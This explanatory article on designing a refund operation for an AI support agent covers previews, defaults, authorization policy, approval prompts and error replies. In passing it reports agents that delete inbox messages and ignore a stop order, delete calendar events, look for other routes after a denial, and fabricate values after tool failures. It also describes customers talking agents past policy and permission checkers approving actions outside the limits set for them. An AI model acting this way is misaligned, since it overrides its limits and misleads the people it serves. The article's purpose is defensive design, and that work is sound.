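This check sometimes refuses a call unnecessarily, for instance because the customer has corrected a phone number. The agent then has to read the order again, which is acceptable for an operation that pays out money. Unnecessary refusals would be more annoying for a document that many people edit at once, so a developer might give each part of it its own version number.

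The web has a standard mechanism for this. A server can label each version of a piece of data with an entity tag. A caller that wants to change the data can send the tag back in an `If-Match` header, and the server rejects the change if the data has been modified since. Gaikwad recommends entity tags only for reading, where they spare an agent from processing the same data twice. For agents that change data, they seem at least as valuable for writing.

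### Previews, and splitting a change in two

A dry run is a call that reports what an operation would do without doing it. In Gaikwad's example, a dry run of archiving a project reports that it would close 14 tasks, notify 6 people and be reversible. An agent asked to tidy up old projects might not have expected to close anyone's tasks, and the dry run lets it ask before archiving.

When `execute` is false, `refund_order_item` runs the same checks and returns the item, the amount and the status "preview". The preview call must not record the idempotency key as used, or the real call would return the preview again. The status matters because some models report success when nothing has happened, and a preview that looks like a completed refund would make that mistake more likely.

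A preview can't confirm that the payment service will accept the refund, and it shows only the effects that its developers remembered to include. The order can change between the preview and the real call, although the version check catches that. The agent can also send different values from the ones it previewed.

To rule this out, developers can split the operation in two. The agent first calls `prepare_refund` with all the details. The application checks them, stores the planned refund and returns a handle that identifies it. The agent then calls `commit_refund` with only the handle, so it can't change the item or the amount. The application can make sure that each planned refund takes effect only once, so the handle can also serve as the idempotency key and the model doesn't have to invent one.

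The Model Context Protocol (MCP) no longer keeps a session between calls, so an application that needs to remember something has to use handles of this kind. Its advice on designing them is useful for refunds. A handle should identify stored state without granting access to it, so the application has to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle. Handles should have no readable structure that would make them easier to guess. The description of the operation that creates a handle should state how long it lasts, and using an expired handle should return an error that says it has expired. For refunds, 15 minutes would probably be enough. The application should also check the order again before it commits the refund, since the order may have changed after the plan was made.

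MCP offers another way to put a step between the request and the effect. A server can answer a call with a question, such as "Delete 3 files?", and the host collects the answer and resends the original call. The server can include state with the question, which the host sends back unchanged. In the announcement's example, that state is a list of three files in an encoding anyone can reverse. If a server relied on that list without signing it, a dishonest client could swap the files after the user had agreed. At the shop, the question would also normally go to the customer, who can't authorize a refund.

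Splitting an operation makes the list of operations longer, adds a call to each task and requires the application to store and delete plans. That seems too much for an $18 refund that passes all its checks. Splitting makes more sense when the change is as serious as deleting a customer's account, or when a person has to approve it, because the approval can then refer to a fixed plan.

### Defaults

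A default is what an operation does when the caller leaves a field out. Agents often leave fields out, so the default should be the behavior that does the least damage.

Dubey (2026), in *AI Agents on Client Sites*, describes a case at Wbcom Designs, a company that builds and runs websites. On November 29, 2026, an agent publishing blog posts called one of the company's own tools with its default settings, which deleted a post's old featured image, the picture shown for the post in lists and previews. The agent did this on ten posts, and all ten still used the deleted image as a banner in their text. Dubey writes that "the default was wrong for that caller" and doesn't blame anyone for carelessness.

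The tool worked as designed. Deleting an old image when a new one replaces it saves space. Someone who knew the posts might have noticed that the banners used the same file, but the agent lacked that knowledge. Reviewing its plan might not have helped either. Dubey points out that if the tool deletes by default, a person who approves a plan to "replace the featured image" also unknowingly approves the deletion.

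The case also shows a risk of making one operation cover a whole task. When developers combine several steps, they tend to include cleanup, so an operation with a harmless name can contain a destructive step. Dubey's rules for tools are to preview before changing anything, to refuse when unsure and never to delete by default. A check of current state could have helped here too, by searching the text of the site's posts for the image before deleting it.

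Following the rule about previews, the shop's `refund_order_item` returns a preview unless the agent sets `execute`. Gaikwad's draft is less cautious, because it returns a preview only if the request includes the header `X-Dry-Run: true`. An agent that forgets the header archives the project. An agent that forgets `execute` only has to make an extra call, and the developers have made this less likely by mentioning the field in the description.

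Naming the field `execute` is also safer than naming it `dry_run` if the code doesn't handle a missing value. In JSON Schema, a `default` is only documentation, and a validator doesn't fill in the missing value, so the application's code has to. Suppose the developers had named the field `dry_run`, documented its default as true and written code that previews if `dry_run` is true and otherwise pays. In many programming languages, that code treats a missing value as false, so a call without the field would send the money. With `execute`, the same mistake would produce a preview.

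Some fields should have no default. If `reason` defaulted to `arrived_broken`, the shop's records would soon list many candles as broken when they had been lost in the mail. Requiring the field forces the agent to choose a value, and the same is true of the amount and the item.

### Hints about an operation's behavior

MCP lets a server attach four hints to an operation. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains them in a post from March 2026. They would apply to the refund as follows:

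| Hint | Question it answers | If omitted | `refund_order_item` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the operation leave everything unchanged? | No | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Does it destroy things and not just add to them? | Yes | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat with the same inputs? | No | Yes |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties or systems? | Yes | Yes |

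The defaults for missing hints are deliberately pessimistic, so the shop has to set only `idempotentHint`. For `destructiveHint`, yes is the better answer, because a host might otherwise skip its warning before a payment that the shop can't take back. The choice is debatable, since a refund adds a payment and deletes nothing.

A host can use the hints to decide when to ask for confirmation, when to show a warning and whether to repeat a failed call. It can't treat them as guarantees, because they are only the server author's claims. A malicious server can label an operation that deletes files as read-only. MCP therefore requires hosts to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

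Even a trusted server can have wrong hints. Suppose an update to the shop's software breaks the lookup of idempotency keys, and nobody changes the hint. A host that automatically repeats failed calls because the hint marks them as safe to repeat could then pay customers twice.

During review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a host could use a flag it can't trust. According to the post, a host can use hints to decide what to show or ask the user, and as one input among several to its rules, but any guarantee needs a real control, such as a sandbox or a restriction on network access. In March, hosts were making little use of the hints, and none showed them when asking a user for approval. The closest comparable feature in wide use was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on.

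The hints also describe a whole operation, not a particular call. A preview of a refund changes nothing, but it carries the same labels as the refund, so a host that asks for confirmation before every destructive operation will ask before the preview too. Wbcom's image tool would have had the same label whether or not a call deleted anything. Developers can avoid this problem by making the preview a separate operation, which they can accurately mark as read-only. In the spring of 2026, Model Context Protocol listed a proposal for checks before a call as a draft, and whether hints should vary between calls was still undecided.

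## Deciding who may make each call

When the shop's developers add `refund_order_item` to the support agent's list, the agent can propose refunds. The application must still authorize every call, which means deciding whether this caller may perform this operation on this object with these values.

The system must decide whether to allow each call, whether or not the model is shown the operation. A model can call an operation that isn't on its list, as it did to buy the Tesla shares. And the support agent needs to see the refund operation whenever a customer reports a broken item, but it should never be able to refund another customer's order.

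### Old principles and the confused deputy

The main ideas are much older than AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists eight design principles for systems shared by several people. One of them, least privilege, means that every program and user has only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from both accidents and attacks. The PocketOS token violated this principle because it was created for web domains but could also delete storage.

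Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder are wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the permission may have changed since. If a manager at the shop suspends the agent's refunds at noon, a refund call at 12:01 has to fail, even in a conversation that began at 11:50.

They also recommend denying access by default and using rules to grant it. A mistake in such a rule usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that denies access lets something through, possibly without anyone noticing.

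These principles don't yet cover a program that is allowed to act but acts for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about this from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated source code into a form the computer could run, kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. That directory also contained the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and the billing information was lost.

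Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the user, and being unable to specify which one it was using for a particular write. Tymshare added a way to choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and carry the permission to use it. With capabilities, a user without access to the billing file could not have given the compiler a capability for that file.

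The support agent is in the same position as the compiler. Its credential works for all of the shop's orders, and the customer supplies the order number. If a customer types a neighbor's order number and the agent passes it on, the application receives a well-formed call from an agent that is allowed to issue refunds. The money would go to the neighbor's card, so the customer would gain little. With an operation for changing delivery addresses, the same gap would let the customer take the neighbor's parcel.

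### Six inputs

The decision can be written as a function:

D(u, a, p, x, v, t) ∈ {allow, ask, refuse}

Here u is the user in the conversation, a is the agent, p is the operation, x is the object (an order and an item), v stands for the other values in the call, such as the amount, and t is the time. "Ask" means a person must approve the call first. The function can also look up stored facts, such as who placed the order and what the shop has already refunded.

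Without *u*, the agent becomes a confused deputy. Without *a*, an agent that writes the newsletter could issue refunds. Without *v*, an $18 refund and a $300 refund would get the same decision, and without *t*, a customer could claim for a mug that broke two years after it arrived.

The model fills in only the operation, the object and the values. The other three inputs have to come from the customer's login, the agent's credential and the application's clock. If the model also filled in a `customer_id` field, a customer could name a neighbor's object, supply the neighbor's ID and pass the ownership check.

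An agent may also hand work to another agent. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that ordinary authorization software handles this badly because it typically considers only the most recent caller. Tallam proposes that the last agent in a chain should have only the permissions that everyone in the chain has:

E = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

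C₁ to Cₙ are the sets of unexpired permissions that the people and agents in the chain hold. If the support agent may refund up to $100 and passes a case to a finance agent that may refund up to $500, the finance agent's limit for that case is $100.

The shop delegates the power to refund, and the customer's identity only determines which orders the agent may refund. If the shop counted the customer as the first member of the chain, E would contain no refunds, because customers can't issue them.

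### A policy for three refunds

The schema for `refund_order_item` rejects every amount above $100, so an employee couldn't approve a larger refund even if the shop owed one. The developers therefore raise the schema's maximum to $500 and put the $100 limit in the policy:

| Condition | Decision |
|---|---|
| The support agent is calling, the order belongs to the logged-in customer, the shop shipped it in the past 60 days, and the customer's refunds over the past 30 days, including this one, total at most $100 | Allow |
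| The same, but the total is above $100 and at most $500 | Ask an employee |
| Anything else | Refuse |

Three customers, none of whom has had a refund recently, now ask for money back on recent orders:

| | Broken mug | Broken espresso machine | Broken lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $18 | $300 | $25 |
| Who placed the order | The logged-in customer | The logged-in customer | Somebody else |
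| Decision | Allow | Ask an employee | Refuse |

The policy uses a 30-day total because otherwise the agent could refund four $90 chairs one at a time without anyone's approval. The earlier limit of 10 refunds a day across all conversations still applies.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends a different default, in which the system checks rules that forbid actions first, then rules that allow them, and sends everything else to a person. That suits a coding agent, since nobody can list in advance all the commands it might need. At the shop, however, it would send employees every attempt to act on a stranger's order, and a dishonest customer could keep trying until they reached a tired employee. Somebody with an unusual but honest claim, such as the recipient of a gift, can still contact an employee in the ordinary way.

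The application should check ownership before it checks anything else about the order. Otherwise a customer would learn something about a stranger's purchase from an error such as "already refunded".

### Why the check belongs outside the model

It's worth writing this policy into the agent's instructions so that the agent can explain the rules to customers, and it would probably follow them most of the time. But the model receives both the instructions and the customer's messages as text, so a customer who writes "I'm the manager and I approve this" might persuade it to break the policy.

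Instructions to an agent can fail even when nobody is dishonest. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. In *AC4A*, Sharma and Grossman (2026) give the example of an agent that is asked to find room on a calendar and deletes events to make room. They therefore treat the agent as untrusted, whatever its intentions.

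A check in ordinary code always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and it takes almost no computing time. Tallam's prototype makes its decisions in a few microseconds, although nobody has yet tested the full architecture with working agents.

### Rules about effects

If a policy covers only `refund_order_item`, an agent that is refused a refund can still call `cancel_order`, which also returns money. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, observes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a denial. So the policy should cover any operation with the same effect, which here is money leaving the shop.

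The simplest way to enforce the $100 refund limit is to put the check in the one piece of code that sends refunds to the payment service, and to make every operation use that code. The check then also covers operations added later. The developers still have to define carefully which refunds the limit covers. Cancelling a $400 order before it ships costs the shop little compared with refunding $400 for goods the customer keeps, so the limit should apply only to orders that have shipped. Store vouchers don't go through the payment service, so they need their own check.

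Rules about effects are harder to write for a host that connects to many companies' servers. Yan built a proxy in which a model reads each operation's name, description and schema and labels what the operation can do, such as spend, send or delete. The user's rules then apply to the labels. On 100 operations the model hadn't seen before, its label for the main action matched the human reviewers' label 90% of the time. In a simulation where the user forbids a category of operations, the proxy failed to stop 14% of the operations in that category. When Yan ran the model repeatedly on ten difficult operations, five got different action labels on different runs. Yan concludes that the labels aren't reliable enough to be a security boundary by themselves. A shop with a dozen operations can label them by hand instead.

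### Credentials and requests for more scope

The credential sets the outer limit on what an agent can do. A good credential for the support agent would work only with the shop's order system, allow only reading orders and refunding items, and expire after an hour so that a stolen copy soon becomes useless.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) explains how servers on the web can issue and check such credentials. It builds on OAuth, a family of standards for giving a program limited access without a password. An authorization server issues an access token with scopes, which are short labels such as `files:read`. The client sends the token with every request. The MCP server must check that the token is meant for it, and must not accept or pass on tokens meant for others. Authorization is optional in MCP, and servers that run on the user's own machine get their credentials in other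 ways.

An agent can start with few scopes and request more when it needs them:

1. The client calls the refund operation with a token that covers only `orders:read`.
2. The server answers with status code 403, the error `insufficient_scope` and the scopes that the call requires, for example `refunds:create`.
3. The client asks the authorization server for a new token with the old scopes and the new one. The authorization server may ask the user to agree.
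4. The client tries again. If that doesn't work after a few attempts, it treats the refusal as permanent.

Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* explains that the July version clarified that clients should keep their earlier scopes when they request more, so that a long task doesn't lose permissions it still needs. As a result, an agent's permissions tend to grow during a task and never shrink. An agent that needed `refunds:create` once would keep it until the token expired. Keeping the old scopes is only a recommendation, so a cautious host could request a separate token for the refund and discard it afterwards.

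The shop's support agent probably shouldn't request more scope, because it acts with the shop's own credential, which a customer can't extend. Model Context Protocol allows clients of this kind to abort immediately.

Scopes are also too coarse for the policy. `refunds:create` doesn't specify an order or an amount. A server may work out the required scopes from the values in a call, so the shop could require a `refunds:large` scope above $100. But once the agent had that scope, it could make any number of large refunds. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, gives the example of an agent that calls `delete_production_database` with a scope the user granted three hours earlier. The token is still valid, so the call goes ahead. MCP has no standard way for the server to require the user to prove they are still there before the call runs.

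### AC4A, and what happens after a denial

AC4A, the system in Sharma and Grossman's March 2026 paper, can express much narrower permissions. Each permission pairs a resource with an action, and resources form a hierarchy. The right to read `Year(2026)::Month(October)` on a calendar covers every day in that month but nothing in November. At the shop, `Customer(2210)` with the action "refund" would cover all of that customer's orders and the items in them.

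AC4A intercepts each call. A permission function, which the application's developers write, takes the operation's name and the actual values and returns the permissions that the call needs. AC4A then subtracts what the agent already has:

resource_difference(Need, Have) → Remaining

AC4A repeats the subtraction for each permission the agent holds and allows the call only if nothing remains. For the mug, the permission function would look up order 5127 and return `Customer(2210)::Order(5127)::Item(0342)`, which the agent's permission covers. For the stranger's lamp, the agent's permission would cover none of what the call needs, so the call would be blocked. AC4A has no built-in way to represent amounts, but applications define their own actions, so the shop could define one for small refunds and another for large ones.

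Access control in AC4A depends on the permission function, because AC4A can't check whether the function's result is right. The paper's sample function for a calendar shows how easily the result can be wrong. It infers the action from words in the operation's name, such as "create" or "update", and treats every other operation as a read. If the calendar also had an operation called `delete_event`, an agent with only read permission could use it.

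The same permissions can apply to an agent that uses a browser. AC4A hides the parts of a page the agent has no permission for, which could include the refund button on the staff screen. But it leaves visible any element the developers haven't listed, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder advise denying access by default.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrate all this with a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking, so there is no measurement yet of how often it fails. They expect denials to be routine and offer four ways to handle them:

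| Mode | After a denial | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The agent asks the user for the permission | The request would have to go to an employee, because the user is a customer |
| Skip | The agent suggests a way around the blocked resource or asks how to proceed | It might suggest cancelling the whole order |
| Infer | A model works out the missing permission and a person confirms it | The employee has to notice if the permission is too broad |
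| YOLO | A model works out the missing permission and grants it | The policy no longer stops anything |

Sharma and Grossman describe YOLO as "not secure at all" apart from the log it leaves, and suggest it for experiments. Skip is safe only if the rules cover every way to produce the same effect.

### How payment protocols limit an agent

Companies that let agents shop for people have had to turn these ideas into specifications. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* defines an allowance that is sent with a customer's card details. Its six required fields are the merchant, maximum amount, currency, checkout session, expiry time and a reason, which so far can only be "one_time". A payment company returns a token with these limits, and the merchant charges the token. If the allowance is $50 at one shop until noon on Friday, the token can't be used for a $60 charge, at another shop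 or on Saturday.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers purchases made while the user is present or away. If the user is present, the merchant signs the finished order, and the user approves it on a screen that no language model controls. The approval contains a hash of the order, a short code that changes if anything in the order changes. If the price rises from $40 to $45 after the user approves, the approval no longer matches and the merchant has to reject it.

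If the user will be away, they sign a set of constraints in advance. Eco's explainer lists these as allowed merchants, a budget, and ranges of amounts and dates. The agent later signs the purchase with its own key, and the companies involved check that the purchase fits the constraints. AP2 requires these checks to use ordinary code, never a language model, and recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish.

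AP2's safeguard against reusing signed constraints looks weak. The same constraints could fit several purchases, so AP2 forbids the shopping agent from presenting them again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. That rule relies on the agent to comply, although AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. Merchants and payment companies would do well to keep their own count of the purchases made under each set of constraints.

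Neither protocol has much of a public record yet. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced that AP2 was moving to an industry association for open standards. According to PPC Land (2026), the FIDO Alliance confirmed the move on April 28 and set up two working groups, one for agent authentication and one for payments. In July, Lumar (2026), which assesses websites' readiness for agents, still rated AP2 as in early pilots and knew of no verified production use by third parties. The Agentic Commerce Protocol is further along in one respect, because buyers can save a payment method for it in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* names a token from the payment company Stripe as the first compatible implementation, and Checkout.com's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* page offers another, labeled beta.

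### Approval by a person

The espresso machine call goes to an employee for approval. Approval is a person's consent to one specific call before it runs, and the person can judge only what the prompt shows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent proceed without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

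With a dedicated operation, the employee could see this instead:

> Refund $300.00 for 1 espresso machine to the card the customer paid with. Reason given: arrived broken. The customer keeps the machine. The shop cannot take the money back. Other refunds to this customer in the past 30 days: none.

Everything here except the reason should come from the application's own data. A customer could talk the agent into writing a persuasive summary, but not into changing the price in the order. The sentence about taking the money back follows *Let the Agent Do It?*, which recommends that prompts show whether an action is recoverable.

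The application then has to tie the approval to what the employee saw. If it recorded only "refund approved for this customer", the agent could ask about $300 and then send $340 because the customer had also mentioned a broken milk jug. With the two-part operation, the employee can approve the stored plan, which the agent can't change. A hash of the approved values, as in AP2, would also work. The employee may take hours to answer, so the plan must stay valid for more than 15 minutes. The employee must also approve through their own login, on a screen that the agent can't operate.

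Even when approval prompts are well written, people who see too many of them stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. In the test where paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, Anthropic found that they stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code users approve nearly every request to run a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People may pay more attention to larger, rarer decisions, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

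Yan tested letting people set rules once instead of asking them about every action. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, a second saw only the actions a model had flagged, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

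| | Approved every action | Model flagged some | Set own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people with their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which deferred the decision, and then said yes two times out of three. The study doesn't establish why. They may have felt that the rules were already protecting them. Nothing real was at stake, and a user could reasonably welcome some of the unrequested actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everybody approved. The gap between the third group and the first is still too large to be chance, but the gap between the third and the second is less certain.

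The shop's policy avoids the worst of this because most refunds don't need an employee's decision. If three of the 40 refunds a month exceed $100, an employee sees three prompts and has time to read them. Even if the employee approves all of them for a year, the shop shouldn't conclude that it can stop asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust.

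### Models as permission checkers

A model can approve or block actions in place of a person, as in Claude Code's auto mode. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The agents worked on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and an answer key specified which objects each task allowed them to change. The checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that went outside those limits. They also blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of the legitimate actions, so they weren't detectably more likely to block an action outside the limits than a legitimate one.

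The checkers usually lacked the information they needed. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old test files in a certain range without saying whose, and the answer key allowed only the user's own. Of the 143 actions outside the limits, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Using a stronger model from the same company didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. It seemed to help Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to give verdicts and the product treats a missing verdict as a block.

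Yang and colleagues then added one statement to each request that named the permitted environment, owner and component, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Legitimate actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, then 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 92%, then 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, then 20% | 29%, then 2% |

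Both kinds of error fell, which is unusual because a stricter checker normally blocks more legitimate work too. Codex blocked fewer legitimate actions, but that drop could be due to chance. The agents also behaved better. When they repeated all the tasks with the statements, none of them proposed an action outside the limits in 384 runs.

Some of the remaining errors came from missing information about what a command referred to. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in an earlier result that the Claude Code and Qwen Code checkers don't read. In a separate comparison of nine models, with the limits stated, adding those earlier results cut wrong approvals of job cancellations from 60% to 4%.

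These results are for complete and correct statements, because Yang and colleagues derived the statements from the answer key. A real user's statement would have gaps. Nobody in the tests was trying to fool the checkers. The verdicts also varied between runs, with Claude Code's checker judging the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the original requests and approving 13, 10 and 16 of them.

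Codex's checker made a different kind of mistake. It approved some actions despite rating them low for authorization, because they wouldn't do much harm. The checker rates how well the request authorizes an action and, separately, how risky the action is. In the second of two runs with the limits stated, it gave 76 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. It blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. For 15 of those 16, its reasons included that the action was reversible, limited or small.

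Under the shop's policy, the application refuses any refund on someone else's order, even a small one of $25, because the ownership check fails.

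## Reporting errors, refusals and missing operations to the agent

When a call to `refund_order_item` fails, the agent must decide whether to correct the call, repeat it, try something else or stop. It usually has only a line or two of error text to base that decision on, so the text is as much a part of the interface as the schema is. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for developers writing TypeScript servers, recommends putting any recovery hint in the text because the model has no other information to use.

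Sometimes the error message doesn't reach the model. The accepted Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors* describes a flight-booking tool that rejects past dates. The coding tool Cursor typically sent a past date three times in a row because the model never received the error message. MCP now includes input validation errors among those that hosts should show the model.

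If the code behind an operation crashes, MCP's TypeScript software sends the agent the internal error message as the reply, even if the developer never planned one. At the shop, that could be a database error that means nothing to the agent and reveals the names of internal tables.

### Four kinds of reply

| Reply | Code | What the agent needs to know | Right next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid input | `invalid_input` | "This value in the call is wrong, for this reason." | Correct the value and call again |
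| Temporary fault | `temporary_fault` | "The action is permitted, but a technical failure got in the way." | Repeat the same call later, a few times at most |
| Refusal | `refused` | "This rule forbids the action, and rewording the call won't help." | Stop, tell the user and offer a review |
| Not available | `not_available` | "The application has no way to do this." | Tell the user and hand the case to a person |

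The messages below are a sample of each from `refund_order_item`. In the first, the agent has used the mug's current list price. The third is about the lamp from somebody else's order. In the last, another customer paid for a mug with a gift card, a payment method the developers forgot when they wrote the specification.

```json
[
  { "code": "invalid_input.wrong_amount", "effect": "none",
    "text": "Not refunded. The call gave 2000 cents, but the customer paid 1800 for this item. Call refund_order_item again with 1800 and a new idempotency_key. If you promised the customer another amount, correct it." },

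  { "code": "temporary_fault.payment_timeout", "effect": "unknown",
    "retry_after_seconds": 60,
    "text": "The payment service did not answer, so the refund may have gone through. Call refund_order_item again in one minute with the same values and the same idempotency_key. This cannot pay twice. Until then, do not tell the customer that the refund succeeded or failed." },

  { "code": "refused.not_in_account", "effect": "none",
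    "text": "Refused by the shop's refund policy. Nothing was refunded. You may refund only orders in the logged-in customer's account, and ord_6203 is not one of them. Do not try to return the money in another way. If the customer received the item as a gift, use hand_to_employee to ask for a review." },

  { "code": "not_available.gift_card", "effect": "none",
    "text": "Not refunded. The shop's software cannot return money to a gift card, and the developers know this. An employee can issue a new card by hand. Use hand_to_employee, and tell the customer that the money has not been returned yet." }
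]
```

The text is for the model, and the other fields are for the host. MCP marks all failed calls with the same flag, so the shop adds its own codes. The host can then delay a repeated call until the minute is over, or stop the agent from trying again after several refusals.

The `effect` field matters most after a timeout, when "not refunded" would be a guess. An agent that believed it might apologize to a customer who already has the money. The replies also mention the idempotency key, because the agent needs a new key only if it corrects the call before sending it again.

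Most of the errors in the specification fit easily into these four kinds. "Already refunded" is harder to place because it breaks no rule. It is closest to a refusal, since neither correcting nor repeating the call can help, but the agent should tell the customer when the money was sent. The limit of 10 refunds a day is also a refusal, even though it will reset by morning, because the agent might keep trying all afternoon if the application reported it as a temporary fault.

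### How agents recover from faults

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine models recover from tool faults. It used 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools and ran each task once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault, for a total of 2,000 cases. An explicit fault produced an error message, while an implicit one produced a plausible but wrong result, such as a negative stock count. Either could disappear after one call or persist. An agent recovered if it repeated the call after a temporary fault or switched to an equivalent tool after a persistent one. If no equivalent existed, it had to stop.

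The table shows how often the models recovered when their instructions warned them that tools might fail:

| | Passing fault | Lasting fault |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Implicit | 27.7% | 17.6% |

An application that knows something has gone wrong should therefore report an error rather than return a doubtful result. The study also hints that the reply should indicate whether the fault is likely to be temporary. In the paper's example, temporary and lasting faults both return an HTTP "Not Found" error, so an agent can tell them apart only by trying again.

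The study varied the agent's instructions rather than the error messages, and adding a warning to the instructions helped a lot in some cases. When tasks included an explicit temporary fault, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 49.0% of them without the warning and 75.5% with it, close to the 77.0% it completed when nothing failed.

The results apply only partly to actions that change data. Some of the study's tools send emails or book flights, but they are simulated, so a retry doesn't send a real second email. At the shop, repeating a refund is safe only because of the idempotency key. The study also rightly counted switching to another tool as success, because the substitutes were equivalent and nobody had forbidden the action. An agent that switched tools after a refusal would be getting around a rule.

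A failure reported as a success can also lead an agent to mislead the user. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as account balances, but every lookup returned something unusable. When the result had an error status, the model never gave a dishonest answer under their standard instructions. When the status was "ok" but the value was replaced with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of its answers were dishonest. Nearly all its dishonest answers presented an invented or unusable value as real. An application that withholds data for lack of permission should therefore return a refusal instead of a successful result with the value removed.

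The best evidence on how to word error messages comes from *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026). Xu and Wu interrupted simulated tasks with a failed call, returned different error texts from the same point in the task, and checked whether five OpenAI models still completed it. The agents could only call the tools provided.

| Failure | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Cause and a vague or impossible step | Cause and a call to make |
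|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired login | 61% | 82% | 45% (run a terminal command) | 84% |
| Rate limit | 59% | 5% | 6% ("Wait before retrying.") | 88% |
| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 28% ("Please re-authorize to continue.") | 53% |

The wording of the error message made almost no difference when the mistake was in the call itself, such as a missing field, because the agent could see what it had sent. For other failures, suggesting a next step worked best when that step was a call the agent could make. Many of these tasks changed data in the simulated applications, so the results apply better to the refund than results from a search test would. However, the test's rate limit let the second call through immediately. A real payment service might require waiting a minute, which an agent without a clock can't do, so the shop gives the host `retry_after_seconds`.

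Advice of this kind is often useless to agents. Among 150 widely used MCP servers, Xu and Wu found 67 error messages about credentials that suggested a next step, and 62 of those steps required a terminal, a configuration change or a web page. Such advice reduced recovery most for the newest model tested, GPT-6 Astra. It recovered from an expired login in 75% of runs when the message gave only the cause, but in 6% when the message also suggested a terminal command. In the runs with the suggested command, it usually left the problem to the user, although it had a tool for logging in.

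### What agents do when a search tool refuses

A search tool normally returns its best matches even if none of them contains the answer. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what happens if it returns a refusal instead. They gave seven agents 557 questions and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, and ran each question both with the full index and without the passages that contained the answer. When those passages were missing, the tool returned one of five replies, and the researchers counted how often the agent ended with "unknown" or something similar.

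| Reply from the search tool | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged | Haiku 4.5 alone | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual passages, all irrelevant | 24.4% | 28.2% | 1.6% |
| The same, with a warning of low confidence | 29.2% | 29.4% | 2.0% |
| An empty list | 79.4% | 48.5% | 2.8% |
| Only `NULL_RESULT` | 79.5% | 49.7% | 3.9% |
| `NULL_RESULT` and an explanation | 83.7% | 57.3% | 2.8% |
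| The same, plus advice to search differently or answer "unknown" | 92.5% | 80.7% | 5.5% |

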